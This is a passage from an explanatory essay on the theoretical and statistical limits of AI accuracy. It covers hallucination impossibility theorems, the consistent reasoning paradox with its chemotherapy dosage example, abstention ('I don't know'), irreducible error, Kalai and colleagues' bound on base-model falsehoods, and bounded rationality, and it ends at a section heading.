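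Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. This follows if people expect a model to answer every question, including whether a given program will halt, but not if the model only has to name capital cities. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that get extra information from search engines or databases. They also say that they have not explained errors on problems within a model's abilities, so a chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia does so for some other reason.

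Their experiment does little to close this gap. They asked language models to list every string of a given length made from two letters. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter. All five models tested, versions of Llama and GPT from 2023 and 2024, failed by the time the strings were seven letters long. The researchers had predicted that models would eventually fail, because the time needed for the list grows faster than the computing time available to a model. But a complete answer at that length has only 128 strings, or 896 letters, far less than the models could handle. One version of GPT-4 listed every five-letter string of a, b and c but failed when the letters were x, y and z. A limit on computing time can't explain that, since the two lists are equally long.

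### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that models will err on infinitely many inputs. They strengthen this result by constructing a single ground truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this ground truth. But they also prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small.

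The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that is right about only the first twenty questions is wrong about infinitely many others, but users will ask one of those only about once in a million times.

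The proof needs several assumptions. Every question must have at least one acceptable answer, though "nobody can prove this either way" may count as one. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions. Every answer in the training data must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they think it would be enough if the most common answer to each question were acceptable. Finally, there must be enough data, and knowing in advance how much is enough requires some information about how long the questions tend to be.

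The proof requires no assumptions about grammar, meaning or whether a program could compute the truth, because its learner only memorises. The learner stores every question in the training data with its answer, repeats that answer when asked the question again, and returns a blank for anything else. Given enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. It resembles Block's machine, which stores a list of conversations, and has the same problem with size. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. If questions can be that long, the proof requires more than that many training examples.

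Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this explosion in the worst case. They think real systems need less data, because real language has regularities that a learner can exploit. They argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a theorem about infinite lists. They make this case well, but it does little to help a developer whose data are limited or partly false, since both are themselves statistical causes of error. The guarantee also no longer holds if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the training data.

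### Worst cases and error rates

The halting theorem doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't specify which programs a checker will be used on. The theorem would hold whether a checker was wrong about half of those programs or none of them. Xu and colleagues' theorems don't give a rate either, because they prove only that certain questions exist, not how often people ask them. Such theorems can't be used to calculate how many mistakes a chatbot will make this week, and the mistakes it made last week don't confirm them.

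Other impossibility theorems about hallucination also need careful reading. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models a language model as a set of components that compete to shape its answer. He proves that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties together, including truthfulness and not creating unearned confidence. Despite the title, he writes that this does not prove that every model or every query must fail, and the overconfident answer may even be correct.

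A worst-case theorem can rule out a guarantee. If a company advertises a program that can always correctly decide whether a given program halts, the claim is false, and no future version of the product will make it true. The company could truthfully promise correct answers for a restricted class of programs, or a checker that is never wrong but sometimes prints "don't know".

Worst cases also matter more when someone is looking for them. A firm that uses a checker only on its own staff's code may go years without encountering a program like Contrary. But an opponent who has the checker's code can write Contrary in an afternoon and submit it repeatedly, and a checker that always answers will be wrong every time.

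## Why giving consistent answers can force errors

The halting theorem leaves open whether a system could be infallible on more ordinary questions than whether a program halts. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that answering consistently can force errors even in simple arithmetic. Their *consistent reasoning paradox* is that, for certain collections of problems, a program can be right about every problem if each comes in only one wording. But any program that accepts all equivalent wordings and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. They conclude that "human-like intelligence in AI necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". This is the most direct modern attempt to prove the stronger reading of Turing's 1947 remark.

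The paper is a preprint from August 2024. There seems to be no journal version, and no published reply disputing the proof, which takes up most of a supplement of nearly fifty pages. Peer review matters less for the central claim, which has a short proof for the paper's main example.

### Two treatments and one dose

In the example, a patient called Jen has two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver the drug at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. She needs a total dose of 1. The task is to find how many seconds of each treatment, *x*₁ and *x*₂, deliver that dose in the least total time. This means minimising *x*₁ + *x*₂ subject to *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = 1, where neither time can be negative.

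The answer is to use only the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the first treatment alone takes ten seconds and the second alone takes two, so Jen should have two seconds of the second. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to two seconds is right. When the rates are both very close to 1/2, a tiny change in which one is higher switches the right answer from about two seconds of the first treatment alone to about two seconds of the second alone. Bastounis and colleagues accept any answer within 0.1 of a right one, but no single answer is that close to both.

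If someone writes the rates as fractions, the problem is easy. Cross-multiplying shows that 4/9 is larger than 3/7, because 4 × 7 is 28 and 3 × 9 is only 27. A short program can compare any two fractions this way without error.

Turing's 1936 paper introduced another way to describe a number, by giving a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. In the version that Bastounis and colleagues use, the program takes a whole number *n* and prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number it describes. Many programs can describe the same number. For example, one program for the number 1 may print 1 every time, while another prints 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Two dosage questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same rates. If a system always gives an answer, Bastounis and colleagues say that it *reasons consistently* when being right about one wording of a problem means that it is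 right about every equivalent wording.

Suppose the first program always prints 1/2, and the second has printed 1/2 a million times so far. The rates may be equal, or the second may be slightly higher or lower. Reading the code does not always settle which. The second program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, printing 1/2 as it goes. If it finds one at step *k*, it prints 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ from then on. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the two rates are equal.

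Jen's doctor can still answer this question. The second rate is never below the first, so using the second treatment alone is right in either case. Bastounis and colleagues stress that finding a right answer can be easier than determining exactly which problem the question describes. They say their problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, and that their result does not follow from the halting theorem by the usual methods.

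### A question that defeats any planner

To make the question hard, either rate must be able to turn out higher. A simplified proof uses the same trick as Contrary, the program that did the opposite of whatever a checker printed:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Planner, which accepts any two rate programs and always answers.
2. Write two rate programs that each contain a copy of Planner. To find its *n*th approximation, each one runs Planner for *n* steps on the question made up of these same two rate programs.
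3. If Planner has not answered within *n* steps, both programs print 1/2.
4. If Planner answered at step *k*, one program goes on printing 1/2 and the other prints 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. The higher rate goes to the treatment that Planner gave less time. If Planner gave both the same time, it goes to the second.
5. Since Planner always answers, the rates do end up different. The only right plan uses just the treatment with the higher rate, and Planner's plan is not close to it.

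The change at step *k* is so small that all the earlier outputs of 1/2 were accurate enough. Padding turns this one question into infinitely many, as it did with Contrary. Giving Planner more memory or time would not help.

The specialised program that is never wrong, which Bastounis and colleagues call SpecialBot, is easy to build because their collections contain only one problem in which the rates tie. Someone chooses one wording for each problem, and SpecialBot stores the chosen wording of the tie with a right answer. For any other question, it runs the two rate programs until the approximations show which rate is higher. It therefore answers every chosen wording correctly. If it receives a different wording of the tie, it runs forever without answering, so it still makes no mistake.

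SpecialBot recognises one text, much as Block's machine recognises stored conversations. Infinitely many other texts describe the same tie, and no program can recognise them all. Despite the paradox's name, Planner's errors come from having to answer every wording, and would occur even if its answers were inconsistent. By the paper's definition, a program that got every wording of every problem wrong would be reasoning consistently.

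### Checking answers and explaining them

A second program can't always tell whether Planner has made an error. Bastounis and colleagues prove that checking the answers is harder than solving the problems, even for a checker that has access to a right answer. Suppose Planner proposes two seconds of the first treatment, and a perfectly reliable source gives two seconds of the second as a right answer. If the rates are equal, both plans are right, but if the second rate is slightly higher, Planner is wrong. The checker would have to find out whether the rates are exactly equal, which no program can always do.

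A checker that tosses coins has the same difficulty. Suppose that for every question in some set, the checker gives the right verdict with probability above one half. Another program can go through the possible sequences of tosses, add up the probability of those leading to each verdict, and give the verdict whose total passes one half. That verdict must be right, so the new program is always right without tossing coins. In the programming language MATLAB, this conversion adds at most 1,800 characters to the code. Since no coin-free checker is right about every dosage question, no coin-tossing checker can beat a guess on all of them.

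From this, the paper concludes that an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI at least as intelligent as humans, cannot be "almost sure" of an answer. Hansen (2026), the abstract of a talk that one of the paper's authors gave in Cambridge in April, likewise claims that a superintelligent AI that is "pretty sure" could rewrite itself to become completely certain.

These claims go beyond the theorem. The theorem's probabilities come from a checker's own coin tosses on one fixed question. They do not limit the share of questions that a checker gets right, which could be 99 in 100. They are also unrelated to confidence based on incomplete evidence, such as a weather forecaster's 70 per cent confidence that it will rain, which she cannot turn into certainty by rearranging her method.

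The paper's next result is that some right answers have no explanation, meaning no proof from the standard axioms of mathematics. This can happen when two rate programs print 1/2 while they search through all possible proofs. If they find a proof that some plan for this question is right, they raise one of the rates slightly to make that plan wrong. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, because success would let the axioms prove the same plan both right and wrong. The rates therefore stay equal, so every two-second plan is right, but none can be proved right from the axioms. SpecialBot could have this wording of the question in its memory and answer it correctly.

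Here, an "explanation" means only that anyone who trusts the axioms can follow the reasoning and see why the plan is right. The reasoning assumes that the axioms are consistent, which cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

### Knowing when to give up

The last part of the paradox is that a program can accept every wording and never be wrong if it may answer "I don't know". The program takes a question and a time limit, then computes closer and closer approximations until it can prove which rate is higher or the time runs out. If it finds a proof, it answers "I know" and gives the plan and the proof. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know". It never needs more than 12 approximations if the rates are a thousandth apart, or 32 if they are a billionth apart.

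With enough time, this program answers every question in which the rates differ. When they are equal, it outputs "I don't know" however long it has. It does this even when both rates are 1/2 and any two-second plan would have been right, because it cannot determine that the rates are equal.

Bastounis and colleagues define a system's *"I don't know" function* as 1 for a question that the system answers when given enough time, and 0 for one that it always declines. For the dosage program, the value is 1 if the rates differ and 0 if they are equal. A program can confirm only a value of 1. It can start with 0 and change to 1 when it detects a difference, but no number of matching approximations confirms that the rates are equal.

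This is why the program needs a stopping point. Imagine a program with no time limit that always finishes, answers whenever the rates differ, and outputs "I don't know" only when they are equal. Someone could write rate programs that run this program, wait until it outputs "I don't know", and then raise one rate slightly. The program would then have declined a question that had a single right answer. Its designers could set a fixed limit of, say, a hundred approximations, but the program would then never answer some questions that more approximations would settle.

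Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, derives a similar trade-off from textbook theorems in a short argument. For a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on everything else. This limit does not apply to some weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every statement. Imamura adds that such results are not estimates of how often real systems hallucinate.

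The paper also says that a trustworthy AI, meaning one that never answers incorrectly, must "implicitly" compute an "I don't know" function. This is nearly true by definition, because for an AI that is never wrong but sometimes declines to answer, the function only records which questions it declines. The more informative result is that no program can divide questions into answered and declined in certain ways.

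### Writing down a system's mistakes in advance

The failing question contains Planner's own code, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that, in MATLAB, it need be at most 3,300 characters longer than Planner. Adding a serial number of about twelve characters to each question is enough to make a trillion different failing questions. If a system has a separate checker, some question that defeats the checker is at most 4,400 characters longer than the two programs combined. The 3,300-character bound also means that a program that is right about all such questions up to a million characters long must itself have more than 996,700 characters.

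Each of these questions is made for one system, so different systems fail on different questions. Another system that runs the rate programs for longer than Planner does would find that the rates differ and choose the right treatment. The two systems could still share all their other errors.

Anyone who has a system's code can write such a question before the system sees it. Developers have case-level prediction for these questions because they know the system will be wrong, although they may have to run the system to learn which wrong plan it chooses. So the theorem gives examples of mistakes that designers can foresee but a system can't avoid if it must answer. Patching the system helps no more than it did with the halting checker.

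This recipe is hard to apply to a chatbot because the question would have to contain the chatbot's code, including all the adjustable numbers set during training. A model with 100 billion of them, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, far more than any chatbot can accept in a question. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to contain only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, which they expect to be tiny. That is plausible for a conventional program, but it is unclear how anyone would separate such a part from the rest of a language model.

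They also tried dosage questions on two 2024 chatbots, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced. Both answered one question correctly and another incorrectly. These mistakes are not evidence for the theorem, which doesn't imply that a system must fail on any question short enough to type into a chat window. A better chatbot could have answered both correctly.

### From paraphrase to intelligence

To apply the theorem to every AGI, the paper argues that an AGI must pass the Turing test, and that passing requires reasoning about arithmetic as consistently as people do. Its everyday examples make this sound reasonable. People treat "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" as the same request. If Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, people will say that Lisa is taller however the question is worded.

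The theorem doesn't forbid a machine from doing this perfectly. It also doesn't force errors about rates written as fractions, decimals or words. It forces errors only when every program that computes a number counts as another wording of that number. Mathematicians don't reason consistently across all those wordings either. Most would give up on Planner's question, so a machine that imitates them well would too.

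The argument also needs an AGI to accept questions of any length. The paper defends this with the question of what the last digit of 00…01 is. A person with a scrollbar can answer it however many zeros there are, so a machine with a maximum input length would eventually give itself away. But people can do this because they can skip the zeros. It doesn't follow that they could answer a dosage question that takes longer than a lifetime to read. (The authors point out that even in a finite universe, anyone with room to store an AI has room to store a question that defeats it.)

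The theorem's most important assumption is that the system always answers, and people do not meet it. Bastounis and colleagues agree, and say that people escape the paradox by admitting when they do not know. The theorem therefore does not show that human-like intelligence must bring mistakes. The program with the time limit accepts every wording and is never wrong, so in the usual sense it is infallible on these questions. Bastounis and colleagues call it "fallible yet trustworthy" because they count being unable to answer as a form of fallibility. They have proved that a system must either make errors or leave some questions unanswered. Turing described this trade-off in 1947 for problems that no machine can solve completely, and the new result extends it to collections in which a specialised program can solve every problem.

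Like the halting theorem, the result doesn't give a failure rate. It also depends heavily on the standard of correctness. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.500000001, a plan that uses only the slower treatment counts as an error, but it makes Jen's treatment only four billionths of a second longer. If a plan only had to keep the total treatment time within a tenth of a second of the shortest possible, a program could accept every description of two positive rates, always answer, and never be wrong. The jump matters more in some of the other problems the theorem covers, such as LASSO, a method statisticians use to pick out the few measurements that matter. There, the choice between two nearly equal candidates can be the whole result.

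### What a chatbot's "I don't know" is worth

Developers can make chatbots decline questions in several ways, such as having the model estimate the probability that its answer is true and withhold the answer if the estimate is too low. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this kind of abstention from refusals for safety reasons, from partial answers, and from the function in the theorem. Ravikumar points out that Bastounis and colleagues never claim that the practical methods compute that function. Ravikumar also doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because current models may not be consistent in the sense the theorem requires.

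The guarantee therefore does not apply to the practical methods. The dosage program outputs "I know" only after it has found a proof. A chatbot that relies on its own confidence has no proof, and it can still make errors even if that confidence is well calibrated.

Ravikumar's table gives results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, declined 75.3 per cent of the questions and answered 19.6 per cent incorrectly, so it was wrong on nearly four in five of the questions it attempted. OpenAI's o1-preview declined only 9.2 per cent and was wrong on just over half of the rest.

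Ravikumar suspects that training models to be honest helps mainly when a model detects its own uncertainty, and much less when it is confident in a wrong answer. The theorem is not about training, so it does not support this conjecture.

Bastounis and colleagues suggest giving a chatbot access to the dosage program and telling it when a question is of that kind. The chatbot would then pass the question to the program and report its answer, including any "I don't know". If it copied the rates correctly, it would never be wrong about these questions, though it could still be wrong about others. Developers could add a similar program for each kind of problem that has a known reliable method.

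## Mistakes from limited evidence and limited time

The dosage program is reliable because each question it receives contains everything needed to answer it, but most questions don't. A doctor has a few test results and a patient's account of the symptoms. A chatbot has learned from a large but finite body of text, and its users ask about people the text barely mentions. Such systems can make mistakes on questions that would be easy for anyone who had the missing fact. They may also have to answer before they have fully used the evidence they have.

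### What past cases leave open

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. All the bread he had eaten had nourished him, but it doesn't follow that the next loaf will, because supposing that it won't involves no contradiction. It would follow if nature were uniform, so that similar loaves always had similar effects. But logic doesn't guarantee that nature is uniform, and the only evidence for it is that nature has been uniform so far. Anyone who relies on that evidence is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

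Hume's argument shows that someone who learns from cases can be wrong about the next one, however many cases there have been. It gives no reason to think that the next loaf is poisonous. In 1996 the American researcher David Wolpert proved a result that sounds worse for learners, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. All learning methods have the same average error on cases outside their training data, if every possible way the right answers could turn out is given equal weight.

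Suppose a forager knows which of ten kinds of mushroom are poisonous and has to judge three more kinds. There are eight possible sets of answers for those three. Whatever she predicts, she gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. Averaged over the eight cases, she gets half of her predictions right, the same as if she tossed a coin. This is true even if she predicts that a new brown mushroom is safe because every brown one so far has been poisonous.

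The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform mixture of all possible worlds. Nearly all the worlds in that mixture have no patterns to learn. For example, a thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and fewer than one in a thousand of those lists can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real subjects do have patterns. Related mushrooms, for example, often contain related poisons, so a forager who expects relatives to be alike will do better than one who expects the opposite.

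The reply doesn't explain how we know that the patterns will continue, as Hume could point out. But it does show that the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a learner will be wrong, since nobody has reason to give all those worlds equal weight. The theorem still shows that a method that beats chance in some worlds must do worse than chance in others. Every learner therefore depends on assumptions about which patterns to expect, and it can go badly wrong where those assumptions are false.

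### The best possible rule

A system can also make mistakes even when all its assumptions are true. Suppose a blood test gives a single number, and every patient has one of two equally common conditions. One is harmless, and its readings follow a bell curve centred on 0. The other needs treatment, and its readings follow a bell curve centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each curve's readings fall within 1 of its centre.

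A doctor who knows all this and uses only this reading will make the fewest mistakes by diagnosing the serious condition when the reading is above 1 and the harmless one when it is below. She will still be wrong about 15.9 per cent of her patients, because 15.9 per cent of those with the harmless condition have readings above 1 and 15.9 per cent of those with the serious one have readings below 1. This is the *irreducible error*, the error rate of the best possible decision rule given the available evidence.

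She can still choose which mistakes to make. If she moves the cut-off to 2, false alarms fall from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent of patients with the harmless condition, but she misses half the serious cases and her overall error rate rises to 26.1 per cent. This might still be the right choice if the treatment were very dangerous and the serious condition were slow to do harm.

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied this reasoning to evolution in 2000 under the name *error management theory*. Where one kind of mistake has regularly cost more than the other, they argued, natural selection favours a bias towards the cheaper kind, even if the total number of mistakes goes up. Suppose the readings come from shapes in long grass, with sticks centred on 0 and snakes on 2. Jumping away from a stick costs an animal 1 unit of energy, and treading on a snake costs it 10. The table compares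 two cut-offs for an animal that meets a hundred sticks and a hundred snakes:

| Cut-off | False alarms | Missed snakes | Total mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 175 |
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 73 |

The more nervous animal makes many more mistakes but suffers less than half as much harm from them. This result depends on how common snakes are. If the animal met ten sticks for every snake, the rarity of snakes would exactly offset the greater harm of missing one, and the best cut-off would again be 1.

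Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) that cautious behaviour doesn't require false beliefs. When sticks and snakes are equally common, a shape with a reading of 0 has a 12 per cent chance of being a snake. An animal could judge that chance correctly and still jump, because a bite is so much worse than a needless jump. The jump is a mistake if it counts as the claim "that is a snake", but not if the standard is keeping expected harm low. So we can't tell from a count of needless jumps whether evolution has given animals false beliefs or just sensible habits.

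### Overlapping patients

Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, argued in The Conversation (2025) that overlap in data may make AI's errors impossible to eliminate, including in medicine. If patients with different illnesses have the same recorded data, a program that works from those data will be wrong about some of them, because it has to give them all the same answer or pick answers at random.

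His research group has tried to measure this limit. In *The Art of Misclassification* (2025), Franco, Febres and colleagues define a quantity that they describe as an upper bound on accuracy for any model and any amount of data. In one of their examples, each case belongs to one of two classes and has a single measurement, *x*, between 0 and 1. The chance that the case belongs to the first class is *x*. The best rule chooses the first class when *x* is above one half, and is right 75 per cent of the time. A large neural network did worse on this problem than a small one, even with a lot of data.

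For real data, nobody knows the true chances, so Franco and colleagues estimate them from similar cases. Their formula amounts to finding each case's nearest neighbours in the data, working out what share of them belong to the most common class among them, and averaging these shares to get the estimated limit. The estimate depends on how many neighbours are included. With very small neighbourhoods, it approaches 100 per cent because no neighbourhood contains more than one class. With very large ones, it falls to the share of the most common class in the whole dataset.

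On some real datasets, ordinary classifiers were more accurate than the estimated limit allowed. One dataset contains car ratings that are fully determined by six listed features, so perfect accuracy is possible, but the estimated limit was well below that. The dataset was small, and a car's neighbours often had different ratings. Franco and colleagues also underestimated the limit for images of handwritten digits, and suggest that their measure of distance puts a 1 and a 7 too close together. These results don't refute the argument about identical records, but they do mean that a hospital could not use such an estimate to conclude that its program's remaining errors are unavoidable.

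Experiments with controlled data give better evidence that classifiers can reach a shared limit. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) used artificial data with adjustable overlap between classes. It found that sufficiently powerful classifiers built on quite different principles all reached the same accuracy, so a cleverer design does not improve accuracy in such cases.

The limit applies only to the measurements in the records, though. If the doctor in the blood-test example could average four readings from each patient, with independent errors, and kept the cut-off at 1, she would misclassify 2.3 per cent of patients instead of 15.9. (Averaging would not help if the readings all had the same error, as they might if they came from the same faulty machine.) Gershenson's argument is therefore strongest where doctors have no further test to order, or no time to wait for the result.

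### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

True and false statements can also look alike. "She was born on 3 March" and "she was born on 4 March" are equally plausible to anyone who has never heard of the woman. Kalai and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on how often certain language models generate falsehoods. The bound applies to *base models*, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text from a large collection. They assume that this text contains no errors, since errors would only lead the models to generate more falsehoods.

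Their proof relates generating statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model was trained on, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can use it as a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is:

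generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

*Generation error* is the share of the model's output that is false, and *judging error* is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. |*V*| is the number of plausible true statements, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that the judge accepts and the share of real text that it accepts. The reasoning is short enough to follow with made-up numbers:

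1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output.
2. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a fifth of the real text. If *δ* is zero, then statements that the judge rejects make up a fifth of the model's output too.
3. Few of those rejected outputs can be true. There are at most |*V*| true statements among them, and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The remaining rejected outputs are false.
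4. So at least three-tenths of the model's output is false, minus |*V*|/|*E*|. The judging error is 15 per cent, the average of a tenth and a fifth, and twice that is three-tenths.

Birthdays are hard to judge because nothing about a name indicates the date, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and only one right one. The difficulty depends on how much of the training text is about people whose birthdays appear in it only once. Turing devised a way of using such one-off cases to estimate how much a sample has missed, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collection has a hundred birthday statements, twenty of them about people who appear nowhere else in it. If you set aside any one statement, its subject will be missing from the other ninety-nine only if the statement is one of those twenty. So about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source should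 be about people who are not in the collection.

A model that predicts such text well must give about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays of people missing from its training data. Nearly all the statements it generates about these birthdays will be false, because the dates aren't in that data. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

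The exact theorem is a little weaker. Its lower bound on the error rate is the one-off rate minus 2/364, to allow for lucky guesses and "I don't know" answers, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, to allow for chance variation in *N* training examples, and minus *δ*. For a perfectly calibrated model, the error rate is at least 18.0 per cent with a hundred million examples and at least 7.7 per cent with a million. With ten thousand, the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the one-off rate, so with enough data the best such model has an error rate close to 20 per cent.

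The argument doesn't extend to every kind of fact. Base models have no statistical reason to get capital cities wrong, because these appear many times in the training text, or to get sums wrong, because these follow rules. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the first version of the bound in 2024, pointed out that the titles of published articles also tend to appear repeatedly. But chatbots were still notorious for inventing titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many, which is a different explanation from the one in their proof.

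A model can also be too simple for the pattern. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of". That gives it no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so if half the sentences begin with "He", it is wrong at least half the time. No amount of training text would fix this, but a model that also used the first word could easily choose correctly.

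### How a model can avoid the bound

The bound doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never does, which uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A model that only repeated documents from error-free training data would not make errors either. Both are consistent with the bound because they are bad at predicting new text, which makes *δ* large. A perfect predictor would also never state a falsehood, but it would need an impractical amount of data.

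Base models tend to have a small *δ* because their training rewards them for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements that the judge accepts, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its score, so training tends to remove the gap. Later training has other aims, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before it and less so afterwards.

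So the bound does not explain why finished chatbots still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it. Developers who choose models by their test scores will tend to favour the ones that guess.

They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty beforehand. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the work published in *Nature*, tests this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. It compares each model's ordinary answers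 with its answers under a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two disagree.

Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered the share of right answers, so developers judging only by accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than the ordinary answers for every model and every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. The experiment supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worth adopting, but it didn't test whether training models under the new rules would reduce hallucinations.

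Other work published in 2026 has refined the first argument without overturning it. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it does. It notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer implies any hallucination once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. An extra assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts avoids this, and a calibrated model's hallucination rate is then close to the share of facts missing from the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns ran simulations varying how much of the training data was novel, hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

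### Stopping before the answer is certain

A system can answer wrongly even when it has enough evidence. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. R1, a reasoning model from the same developers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question contained all the evidence either model needed, but V3 answered without working through it.

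The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made limits of this kind central to the study of decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that economists' theories assumed people could compare every option and work out all the consequences. Real people have limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and Simon called rationality within these limits *bounded rationality*. Someone selling a house, for example, can't wait for every possible buyer, so she may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Simon called this strategy *satisficing*. A better offer might have arrived the next day, but waiting for it could have cost her more than the extra money it would have brought.

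*Resource-rational analysis* is a way to work out exactly how much thought is worthwhile. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the approach in a 2020 paper of that name, look for the method that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes, then compare it with what people do. The best method by this measure may be a shortcut that often fails.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, found that the best policy can be to decide after very little thought. In a simple version of their calculation, someone makes a long series of choices between two options. The chance that the first option is right varies evenly from 0 to 1 from one choice to the next. She doesn't know this chance, but she can recall past examples, and each one favours the first option with exactly that chance. She goes with the majority of the examples she recalls. If each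 choice takes ten seconds plus one second for every example, these are her results:

| Examples recalled | Right answers | Right answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 180 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 171 |

If only right answers count, she should recall one example and accept being wrong a third of the time. Thinking longer would make each answer more reliable, but she would have fewer right answers by the end of the hour. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, recalling three examples would be slightly better than recalling one. The best error rate therefore depends on how much mistakes matter and on what else she could do with the time.

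An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), illustrates how far off a hurried answer can be. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median estimate was 512. The other group saw the same numbers in the opposite order, and their median estimate was 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upwards, but not nearly enough. Those who started with 8 × 7 × 6 reached a large number sooner and so guessed higher.

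Any of the students could have found the answer with a pencil and a couple of minutes, so the time limit clearly contributed to their low estimates. But stopping early does not by itself make an estimate too low, since a student who knew how fast such products grow could have raised the estimate to compensate. The experiment also did not test whether the students made the best use of their five seconds.

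Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing that in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*. They separately varied the penalty for taking time and the penalty for error, and let people decide how long to spend on a numerical estimate. In both experiments, people moved less far from their starting point when the penalty for time was higher, and further when the penalty for error was higher.

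A common complaint about resource-rational analysis is that a theorist can make any blunder look rational by inventing a suitable cost of thinking. Here the researchers answered that complaint by setting the costs themselves and predicting the direction of the change. But people could respond to costs in the right direction and still think far too little or too much. It is also unclear how anyone finds the best amount of thought, since working that out takes thought as well. The usual answer is that evolution and practice have already given people habits that suit the situations they commonly meet, so they have little left to work out. Those habits may fail in an unusual situation.

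### What more data and computing power change

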